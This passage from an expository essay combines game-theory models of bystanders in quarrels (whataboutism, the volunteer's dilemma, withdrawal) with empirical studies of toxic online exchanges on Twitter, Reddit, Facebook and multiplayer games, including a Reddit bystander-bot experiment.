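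The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin considered an intermediate case in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). People in each of two ethnic groups know a good deal about members of their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart. Fearon and Laitin describe two ways to deter offences between the groups. In a "spiral" regime, one person's offence leads the victim's whole group to stop cooperating with the offender's whole group. Under "in-group policing", the victim's group ignores the offence and leaves the offender's own group to punish it.

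Suppose that 50 traders from one village each meet a trader from another on every market day, with the standard payoffs. While everyone cooperates, the two villages together earn 300 points a day. If one trader cheats and sets off a spiral of retaliation between the villages, the total falls to 100 points a day for as long as the spiral lasts. If the cheat's neighbours instead punish him by defecting once while he cooperates, each punishment lowers the pair's combined payoff for that round by only 1 point, from 6 to 5.

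In a spiral, everyone in both villages is drawn in, because every trader from the other village will defect against them and their best response is to defect too. With in-group policing, the victim's friends must stay out, and the offender's friends must punish him. This contains mistakes much better, but the victim's friends have to trust that people they hardly know will punish one of their own.

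### Condemning one's own side

In *Whataboutism*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) model how people may stop criticising their own side. Whataboutism means answering a criticism by pointing to a similar offence that someone on the critic's side committed and nobody on that side criticised.

In the model, a member of one camp can say something offensive about the other camp. His satisfaction from doing so is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and g, where g is a little above 1. If he speaks, people chosen at random from either camp respond in turn. Each either condemns the offence or backs it, and a member of the offender's camp who keeps silent counts as backing it. The first condemnation ends the exchange, and the previous speaker loses 1 point if he was on the offender's side. A member of the offender's camp therefore risks losing a point even if he keeps silent.

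Write e for the probability that a member of the offended camp condemns the offence when it is their turn. Write x for the proportion of the offender's camp who would refrain from the offence themselves and condemn it in others. The next speaker is equally likely to come from either camp, so if nobody can answer a condemnation, backing the offence has an expected cost of ½x + ½e. People refrain if their satisfaction is below that amount, which gives

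x = e/(2g − 1).

When people can use whataboutism, a speaker still loses 1 point if condemned by their own camp. A speaker condemned by the other camp loses nothing if they can recall an equally or more sensitive occasion when someone in that camp gave offence without being criticised by their own side. In the stable equilibrium, this answer fails with probability e − 2g + 2, and x falls to its value without whataboutism multiplied by that probability. If e − 2g + 2 is zero or less, the answer always works and x is zero.

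The next table shows what this means if e is 50%. The second column gives the share of people who would offend even if they were certain to be punished.

| g | Would offend regardless | Refrain and condemn, without whataboutism | Refrain and condemn, with whataboutism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.1** | 9% | 42% | 12.5% |
| **1.2** | 17% | 36% | 3.6% |
| **1.25** | 20% | 33% | 0% |

The effect is large because it reinforces itself. When outside criticism is easier to deflect, fewer people restrain themselves or rebuke their own side. The other camp then has more unpunished offences to cite, which makes outside criticism even easier to deflect. In the last row, members of the offended camp still condemn offences, and each exchange still ends when one of them does so, but the condemnation no longer leaves anyone worse off.

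Polarisation makes matters worse. If people on both sides feel 10% more strongly, g rises from 1.1 to 1.21, e rises from 50% to 55%, and x drops from 12.5% to about 5%. Norms last longest on the most sensitive subjects, where offending brings less satisfaction and outsiders object more.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that a condemnation ends the exchange, so their model cannot show whether condemning someone calms a quarrel or inflames it. They also assume that the only thing people lose by rebuking their own side is the satisfaction of backing it. In a real political party or family, a critic may also lose friends, which would make such criticism rarer than the table suggests.

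### Leaving it to someone else

Bystanders who all want a quarrel to stop may still do nothing, because each hopes that another will act. Kim traces research on this to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours reportedly witnessed without helping, though later investigators found that report badly exaggerated. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley then showed in experiments that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. One reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when more people could help.

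The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, shows that the same thing can happen without any confusion about responsibility. There are N onlookers, and each gains b if at least one of them intervenes. Anyone who intervenes pays c, which is less than b. Suppose each onlooker stays out with probability q. If Chloe intervenes, she gets b − c. If she stays out, she gets b unless all the others stay out too. For her to be willing to do either, the two must be worth the same:

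b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

If each of N onlookers independently stays out of a quarrel with probability q, the chance that nobody intervenes is q^N. In one example, each onlooker gains 10 points if the quarrel ends, and anyone who intervenes loses 2 points.

| Onlookers | Chance that each one intervenes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
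| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A victim is safest with a single onlooker. Onlookers don't benefit from having others present, because each expects 8 points however many there are, the same as an onlooker would get by acting alone.

There are also equilibria in which one particular person always intervenes. If everyone expects Chloe to step in because she is the manager, nobody else needs to, and she will because otherwise nobody would. Making one person responsible therefore solves the problem. The dilemma also disappears if intervening is dangerous for one person but safe for several together. Kim cites a meta-analysis in which other bystanders sometimes encouraged intervention by providing support.

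People who join a fight don't have this reason to hold back. Everyone nearby benefits when a quarrel ends, but only the joiner gets the pleasure of attacking or an ally's gratitude. When more people join, each may also face fewer counterattacks. A larger crowd can therefore discourage people from making peace without discouraging them from joining in.

### Leaving altogether

Antoci, Delfino and colleagues (2016), in *Civility vs. Incivility in Online Social Interactions*, study a population whose members can be polite or hostile online, or can withdraw from social networks and keep other contact to a minimum. Withdrawing brings a small, constant payoff, while the payoff from staying depends on who else is on the networks.

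Suppose a polite person gains 3 points from meeting another polite person, loses 1 from meeting a hostile one, and gets nothing from meeting someone who has withdrawn. Withdrawing gives 0.5 points. If 60% of the population are polite and 40% hostile, staying polite gives 1.4 points on average, so it is better to stay. If 70% have withdrawn and the rest are evenly divided between polite and hostile, staying polite gives only 0.3 points on average, and it is better to withdraw.

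Each departure can therefore give others a reason to leave. Antoci and colleagues find that a population in which everyone has withdrawn is always stable, because nobody gains by coming back alone, and that it leaves everyone worse off than any other stable state. People who dislike hostility are probably the most likely to leave, and they also have the most reason to intervene, so the remaining quarrels may have fewer peacemakers.

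### When the exchange seems about to end, or endless

A bystander's best choice also depends on how long she expects the quarrel to last. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this and are not findings about how people behave, online or elsewhere. Let w be the persistence probability, Chloe's estimate of the chance that a hostile round will be followed by another. The number of further hostile rounds she should expect is

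w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w),

which is 1 when w = 0.5 and 19 when w = 0.95.

Suppose Chloe loses 1 point in each further round of the quarrel, even if she does nothing. If she intervenes, she loses 3 points and has a 30% chance of ending the quarrel at once. If she joins, she gains 2 points immediately, perhaps from one side's gratitude, but loses half a point to attacks in every further round. Assume for now that she can't leave. The table compares joining and intervening with staying silent.

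| w | Further rounds expected | Joining | Intervening | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | +1.5 | −2.7 | Join |
| **0.875** | 7 | −1.5 | −0.9 | Stay silent |
| **0.95** | 19 | −7.5 | +2.7 | Intervene |

Chloe gains from joining only if she expects fewer than four further rounds, meaning w is below 0.8. The quarrel will then probably end before the other side can do much to her, which also makes a parting shot tempting. She gains from intervening only if she expects more than ten further rounds, meaning w is above about 0.91, because a quarrel that is about to end anyway is not worth the trouble of stopping. Between those two values of w, she does best to stay silent.

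She has less reason to intervene if others will too. If one other person is sure to try at the same time, with the same separate 30% chance of success, her own attempt at w = 0.95 is worth only 1 point. If two others are sure to try, she loses slightly more than she gains by trying.

The pattern depends on the assumptions, and three changes can reverse it.

**Free exit.** If Chloe can leave without losing any points, leaving an endless quarrel saves her all 19 points, while intervening is worth only 2.7. Joining, collecting her 2 points and then leaving before anyone hits back is better still, worth 21. This is also her best choice when the end looks near, so she now joins in both cases. At w = 0.95, intervening becomes her best choice again only if she would lose more than about 18 points by leaving, as she might if it meant giving up a job or a circle of friends.

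Suppose the bystander enjoys fighting, and each further round gives her 1 point of pleasure. After subtracting the harm from attacks on her, she still gains half a point a round, so joining is worth 2.5 points when w = 0.5 and 11.5 when w = 0.95. An endless quarrel is now the more attractive one to join.

Joining can change how long the quarrel lasts. Chloe's support might make the other side give up, reducing w from 0.95 to 0.5. She would then expect one further round instead of 19, and joining would be worth 19.5 points, far more than intervening. But her attack might also turn a quarrel that was nearly over into a lasting one. If it raised w from 0.5 to 0.95, she would lose 25.5 points by joining, and she would lose points with any rise from 0.5 to above two thirds. Joining is therefore riskier when Ben and Anna are close to a truce than when Ben is about to leave for good, even if w is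 equally low in both cases.

Chloe may also be unsure of w. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95. She should average the expected numbers of further rounds, 1 and 19, which gives 10. Joining would then lose her 3 points, and intervening would just break even. If she instead averaged the two values of w, she would get 0.725, expect only about 2.6 further rounds, and wrongly conclude that joining was worthwhile. If the quarrel continues for three more hostile rounds, she should be about 87% sure that w is 0.95 and expect nearly 17 more. Intervening would then be worth about 2 points.

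## What happens to bystanders of hostile exchanges online

Chloe's decisions in the last section rested on made-up payoffs. Social networks and online games record what real people do when someone nearby turns hostile, but these records rarely show who was watching and chose to do nothing.

Most researchers who use these records find hostile messages with software. Google's Perspective, a common tool, scores how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and researchers call comments above a chosen score "toxic". A toxic comment isn't always a hostile act. In *The Power of Social Norms*, Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had two people read 200 toxic replies from Twitter, and only 61 of the replies attacked a person or a group. The rest scored highly for other reasons, such as swearing or insulting a film.

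### How often people answer in kind

Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues collected 85,389 Twitter conversations from three days in April 2020 for *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2021). In 19,702 of them, at least one tweet was toxic. The reply after the first toxic tweet was toxic in 16% of these conversations and non-toxic in 50%. In the other 34%, nobody replied again.

The 16% is not quite a rate of retaliation, because the researchers could collect only direct replies to the opening tweet, in the order people posted them. In about half of the toxic conversations, the opening tweet was itself toxic, so the next reply answered a toxic tweet. In the others, the toxic tweet was a reply, and the next person to reply was answering the opening tweet and may never have seen the toxic one. A toxic reply may also be enthusiastic agreement in the same toxic language. If conversations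 that stopped are excluded, the toxic share rises to 25%.

A later study, *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2022), examined how targets responded in 79,799 conversations from 2021, including replies to replies. In 10,953 of them, someone aimed a toxic reply at the author of the opening tweet. Of these targets, 14.5% posted at least one toxic reply, compared with 4.4% of other authors. About 31% did not reply, delete the tweet, unfollow the attacker or react in any other way the researchers could detect. Of the targets' direct replies to toxic tweets, 13.4% were toxic.

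A tit-for-tat player would have retaliated every time. As the section on deterrence explains, a player deters attacks if p − q is greater than c/b, where p and q are the player's chances of responding peacefully to a peaceful act and to a hostile one, b is what a peaceful response is worth to the attacker, and c is what the attacker gives up by holding back. If we treat the Twitter figures as though they described single moves, p is 95.6% and q is 85.5%, so p − q is about 0.1, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. Retaliation that rare would deter only attackers who value a peaceful response at least ten times as much as what they give up by holding back.

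This rough calculation may overstate how much targets retaliate. Conversations in which someone attacked the author averaged 16 tweets, compared with 5 for the rest, so attacked authors had more chances to post something toxic. The link between attacks and toxic replies remained after the researchers controlled for conversation size. Targets were also more likely to post toxic replies when a larger share of the participants had attacked them.

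In longer exchanges between two people, one often stays friendly while the other is hostile, so these exchanges don't look like tit-for-tat either. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024) found this in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, which studied what followed 38,041 replies to hateful posts on Reddit, a network of discussion forums. They used software to label posts as antisocial (for example, offensive or abusive) or prosocial (for example, polite or empathetic), and looked at pairs of users who had each written to the other at least twice.

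Alternating retaliation can't explain this pattern, because it makes each player hostile about half the time, and Yu and colleagues compared how often each player was hostile over the whole exchange. An unconditional cooperator facing an unconditional defector would produce the pattern, as would a very lenient player facing a rude one. The evidence is a statistical test showing that the average gap between partners wasn't zero. Modest gaps in many pairs could produce the same result, so the test can't be used to determine how many pairs behaved in opposite ways.

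Yu and colleagues also found that 4,537 users who had received both antisocial and prosocial posts returned to the conversation more often after the antisocial ones. An attack can therefore keep someone in a conversation without making them hostile, so people may argue at length without trading insults.

Tit-for-tat describes only a minority of replies on Twitter. Most people who are attacked there respond civilly or not at all. This fits generous tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and unconditional cooperation about equally well, since these rules differ mainly in how a player responds to repeated attacks. Silence is especially hard to classify because someone who doesn't reply may have forgiven the attack, been afraid to answer it, or never read it.

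### Whether the first reply sets the tone

A bystander who sees one hostile reply to an attack may conclude that hostility is normal there. Salehabadi and colleagues reported a difference that seems to support this. After the first reply to a toxic tweet, the average toxicity of what followed was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 if that reply was also toxic, compared with 0.03 if it was not.

Most of this difference is probably an artefact. About 70% of the toxic conversations had only two tweets, so at most about 5,900 could have had a third, yet the comparison used 12,999 conversations. In more than half of these, the first reply was the only tweet that could have followed the toxic one. The researchers must have counted that reply as part of "the rest" of the conversation, and so partly compared first replies with themselves.

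Aleksandric and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by not counting the first reply among the later ones. They compared 2,230 conversations that had enough replies. The share of later replies that were toxic was about 5 percentage points higher after the most toxic possible first reply than after the least toxic possible one. This difference is not negligible, because the share averaged only about 5%. But the first reply and all the other factors in their model together explained only 2.3% of the variation between conversations.

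When the first reply was toxic, about 31% fewer people also posted non-toxic replies afterwards. The researchers did not control who posted the first reply in either case. They accounted for broad topics such as sport and news, but a tweet about a particular referee could provoke both a hostile first reply and hostile later ones, even if the repliers did not influence each other.

### Contagion, common causes and choice of company

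People near hostility are more often hostile themselves, for at least three possible reasons. One is contagion, in which hostility spreads from one person to another. The other two can produce the same pattern without contagion. Both people may be reacting to the same event, such as a taunt from an opponent, or hostile people may seek each other out, which researchers call self-selection.

Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024), in *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, tried to separate these explanations in *Call of Duty: Warzone*, a shooting game in which people play alone or in small teams. Software monitored voice chat and flagged toxic speech. The researchers used a method called instrumental variables, which worked like this for teams of two:

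1. They calculated how often each player's teammate had used toxic speech in matches with other people.
2. They used this record to predict whether the teammate would be toxic in the current match.
3. They checked whether the player was more likely to be toxic when the prediction was higher, compared with that player's own average.

A taunt during the current match can't change how the teammate behaved in earlier matches with other people, so it shouldn't affect the prediction. Comparing the player with their own average accounts for their general tendency to be abusive.

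Across all teams of two, a toxic teammate raised a player's chance of being toxic by 7.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.26%. Pairs matched by the game are the most informative because neither player chose the other. In those pairs, a toxic teammate raised the chance by 2.9 points, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 5.2 points, compared with an average of 0.10%. Players' choice of teammates therefore can't explain the whole effect.

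Both increases are about 28 times the average, which is why Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez call toxicity viral. But even with a toxic teammate, about 97 in 100 players in the assigned pairs did not become toxic. In teams of four, three toxic teammates raised a player's chance of toxicity by 6.5 percentage points, so one toxic player would add only about 0.07 toxic players across the team, a rate at which an infection would soon die out.

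Morrier and colleagues later used records of who heard abuse in another game, *Modern Warfare III*, where two teams compete. Some players join with friends as a "party", and the game assigns the rest of their teammates. The table shows, in percentage points, how much hearing one toxic player raised a listener's chance of being toxic in the same match. The average chance was below 0.1%.

| Who was toxic | Listener's team won | Listener's team lost |
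|---|---|---|
| **An opponent** | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| **A teammate assigned by the game** | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| **A friend in the same party** | 59.9 | 69.5 |

The increase after hearing an opponent probably includes a good deal of retaliation, because the listener may have been the target. That increase was much larger when the listener's team lost, and the researchers suggest that winning may feel like enough revenge. A listener who hears an assigned teammate is more likely to be a bystander, and the increase in that case was about 2 points.

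The figures for friends are so large that one abusive player with two friends in the party would, on average, lead more than one other player to become abusive. They are also the figures most open to doubt as evidence of contagion, because a player who feels like being abusive one evening may choose to play with a friend who is known for it. The friend's past record would then predict the player's behaviour even if neither influenced the other. Comparing the player with their own average doesn't account for changes in mood from one evening to the next.

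The method has another weakness, even when teammates are assigned. Someone with a long record of abuse may also play selfishly or sabotage the team, and listeners may be swearing about that. The estimates would then include reactions to everything that person does, not only to their language. The Warzone study also counted later matches in a teammate's record, and events in the current match could have influenced those. The *Modern Warfare III* study counted only earlier matches, but it lacked exposure records for about 35% of the toxic speech.

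Many listeners responded by staying away. Players normally took about four hours to start another match. After hearing a toxic opponent, they took 24 hours longer if they had won and 61 hours longer if they had lost. Abuse from assigned teammates added about 18 to 23 hours, while abuse from friends had no clear effect. Antoci and colleagues modelled this kind of withdrawal, which can make the remaining players more hostile on average even if none of them has changed.

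### Hostility that outlasts the exchange

Players can also carry hostility into a match with different people. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, followed 1,358 players of the team game *Dota 2* through 51,771 match appearances. Players who had encountered toxicity in earlier games were more toxic in later ones, and toxic teammates had a far stronger influence than toxic opponents. Highly skilled players resisted the influence of opponents but not of teammates.

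This differs from the result in *Modern Warfare III*, where abuse from opponents had a much larger effect than abuse from assigned teammates. One possible reason is that Morrier and colleagues measured replies within the same match, when listeners could still retaliate against the opponents who had abused them. By the next match, those opponents have usually gone and listeners can no longer retaliate against them, but a habit picked up from teammates can continue after the teammates leave.

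A longer break between matches did not reduce the spread of openly toxic language, and subtler toxicity from teammates spread more after a longer break. Qian and colleagues think that players turn this subtler kind into a habit. The hostility continued after the interaction with the abusive teammate had ended, and its next targets were people who had no part in the original quarrel.

Altenburger, Kraut and colleagues found a similar pattern in Facebook discussion groups in *Consequences of Conflicts in Online Conversations*. They defined conflict as hurtful or demeaning attacks, not mere disagreement. They matched each of 28,071 conversations containing such attacks with a similar conversation without them in the same group, and compared what the participants did over the next four weeks. Conflict was followed by more conflict, more negative language and less activity in the group.

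The researchers expected that reporting an attack to the group's administrators would discourage further attacks, both by the attacker and by people who saw the report's consequences. They compared 2,447 reported conflicts with 2,447 similar unreported ones. After a report, conflict and negative language increased and activity fell. One explanation is that administrators often did nothing, so attackers had little reason to fear a report. Another is that members reported the worst conflicts. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and software may not distinguish an insult that touches on an old grudge from any other insult.

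### When "bystanders" turn out to be fighters

Some apparent evidence that bystanders become hostile comes from how researchers define a bystander. In *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) studied replies to 13 female journalists on Twitter, many of whom faced abuse that looked organised. Their software labelled each reply, not each person, by its attitude to the journalist's post. It classed replies that opposed the journalist as attackers, those that sided with her as supporters, and those that were neutral towards the post as "bystanders".

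As threads grew deeper, supporters became rarer, bystanders became more common, and bystanders' replies became more toxic. People also replied faster. The researchers suggest that attackers may provoke bystanders into hostility.

The software labelled about a third of the attackers and supporters as bystanders later in the conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people had started attacking each other. For example, an attacker might insult a journalist, a supporter might insult the attacker, and the two might then trade insults for another ten replies without mentioning her. The software could label all ten as bystander replies, although both people had been involved from the start. Counting those replies as evidence that bystanders joined in would overstate how far the hostility spread.

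To measure whether hostile exchanges draw in bystanders, researchers would have to follow people who have seen an exchange but not yet taken part, but Twitter's public records don't show who has read a thread. Even a newcomer's first message is ambiguous, since they may have come because of the fight or may already have intended to comment on the original post.

### How onlookers judge retaliation

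A bystander who is considering joining in also has to think about how others will judge them. Under the image scoring rule, retaliating damages the retaliator's reputation as much as attacking without cause would, while under the simple standing rule, justified retaliation does no damage.

Osborne and colleagues used 2.25 million Reddit comments and five experiments on 848 people to study how onlookers judge retaliation. Onlookers judged retaliators less harshly than the people who had started the hostility. They still rated retaliators below the midpoint of the scale, and below people who had replied civilly.

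Neither reputation rule predicts this. Onlookers evidently take the provocation into account, as they would under the standing rule, but they don't fully excuse the retaliation. A civil reply earns the best reputation, so the target of an insult has a reason to stay polite when many people are watching, even if a hostile reply might deter the attacker. Onlookers may be even less willing to excuse a bystander who joins in, because nobody attacked that person. In a quarrel between two hostile groups, however, each side's supporters may judge their own members much more kindly than neutral onlookers would.

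Velez and colleagues found that context affects how malicious an act seems, so onlookers may also disagree about whether a reply was retaliation or a first attack.

### What happens when someone steps in

Constructive intervention seems to be rare. Aleksandric and colleagues read the threads that followed the 61 genuine attacks in their sample of 200. They looked for replies that tried to resolve the conflict, for example by politely correcting a misunderstanding or defending the target without insulting anyone. Only 12 of the 61 threads contained such a reply. Of the 1,440 replies that people posted after the attacks, 20 tried to resolve the conflict.

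Across all 9,107 conversations in the study, each additional participant before the first toxic reply was also associated with about 2% fewer people posting non-toxic replies after it, or about 18% fewer for ten additional participants.

This looks like the diffusion of responsibility that Latané and Darley described, but the effect is stronger than in the volunteer's dilemma. In the last section's example, the expected number of people who intervened stayed at about 1.6 for any crowd from two people to a hundred, whereas on Twitter the number of civil repliers fell. One simple explanation is that a toxic reply that arrives after dozens of others may go unread. The researchers also counted every non-toxic reply, whether or not it tried to stop a fight.

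In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervention works on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. Their software looked for personal insults and randomly assigned each of 26,298 insulters to a treatment group or a control group. A bot replied once to each of the 2,955 people in the treatment group, using an account that looked like an ordinary user's. The control group got no reply.

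The researchers had written 35 messages using seven strategies. Some messages showed appreciation for the person's views but asked for friendlier language. Others told people to stop fighting, proposed a compromise, apologised for the tense situation, or contained a humorous image. The researchers then counted each person's insults over the following week.

The bots made no overall difference to whether people insulted anyone again. The effect on the number of insults depended on how the person had behaved in the month before:

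| Share of earlier comments that were insults | Estimated change in number of insults after a bot's reply |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 6% more |
| **5%** | no change |
| **20%** | 18% fewer |

These figures are derived from the coefficients that Hemphill and colleagues report. The apparent benefit was limited to frequent insulters, and insults did not fall as a share of their comments. The researchers suggest that these people may have become less active without becoming more civil, though they found no overall difference in the number of comments.

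Hemphill and colleagues conclude that appreciation was the most effective strategy, but this too holds only for frequent insulters. Among people who had rarely insulted anyone, those who received an appreciative message posted more insults than the control group. Only 269 people received such a message, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test the strategies separately. The results better support the conclusion that a single polite reply from a stranger usually changes little than any conclusion about which polite reply to send.

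The experiment followed the insulter across Reddit for a week but did not test whether the bot's reply ended the quarrel sooner, whether the target felt supported, or whether other readers held back. The researchers kept the bots out of forums about sports, gaming, mental health and men's rights because their earlier trials suggested the replies would be unwelcome there. A human bystander can also do things the bots did not, such as answer a follow-up question or speak as a friend of the person who lost their temper.

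### Does the apparent end make people join?

In the last section's example, Chloe gained by joining a quarrel that seemed nearly over and by trying to stop one that seemed endless. Changing her payoffs reversed the pattern. Only evidence about real bystanders could show which pattern is more common. None of the studies described above tested the prediction, because none varied how close to ending an exchange seemed.

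Thread depth is a poor substitute for w because it records how long an exchange has already lasted, and w concerns what comes next. Thirty hostile replies may suggest to one reader that thirty more will follow, and to another that the two people must be getting tired.

Deep threads are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 calm threads and 100 hostile ones begin together. At each step, a calm thread has a 50% chance of getting another reply, and a hostile thread has an 80% chance. After five steps, about 3 calm threads and 33 hostile ones are left. The hostile share has risen from 50% to 91%, although nobody has become more hostile and no bystander has joined. This effect alone could produce a rise in toxicity with depth like the one in the journalists' threads.

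Deeper conversations are not always more hostile. In Yu and colleagues' Reddit conversations, prosocial posts outnumbered antisocial ones when two people kept talking. On Twitter, Aleksandric and colleagues found that deeper conversations had more people posting non-toxic replies after an attack. These studies measured different things in different settings, so they don't contradict the findings on journalists' threads, but they show that a long thread can't be assumed to be hostile.

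Rains and colleagues (2025) distinguish persistent hostile sequences from sporadic ones. This distinction is closer to w because it concerns whether the hostility continues, not just whether the conversation does. It can show how often each pattern occurs and what tends to accompany it. But an observer can classify a sequence only after it has played out, and bystanders have to decide whether to join before then. People may have joined a persistent sequence because it looked endless, or their joining may have made it persistent.

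The break between matches in *Dota 2* is closer to a real ending, since the players usually separate, but it doesn't show what anyone expected during the first match. The difference between winning and losing in *Modern Warfare III* doesn't show this either. It changes how people feel about the match more than how long it will last.

An experiment could separate the two meanings of "about to end". Researchers could show all participants the same argument and randomly assign them to three groups. They would tell the first group that the thread will close in five minutes, which ends the interaction and makes a parting shot safe. The second group would learn that the thread will stay open but one side has just offered to make peace, so only the hostility seems likely to end. The third would learn that the two people have argued every day for months. Participants would say how many more hostile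 replies they expected, then choose whether to join, intervene, stay silent or leave.

If people join mainly when they think they will escape retaliation, the thread that is about to close should attract the most attacks and the peace offer fewer. If they join because they enjoy a fight, the months-long argument should attract the most. Penalizing people for leaving would test the other assumption that Chloe's choice depended on.

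Game companies may already have some of the records needed to test whether people join in a hostile exchange more when little time remains for anyone to answer them. Players can see the end of a match coming, and voice-chat software can record when each remark occurs. Researchers could compare the final minute with earlier minutes for the same players, in matches where the game assigned their teammates. The score would complicate the comparison, because a team about to lose has another reason to be angry.
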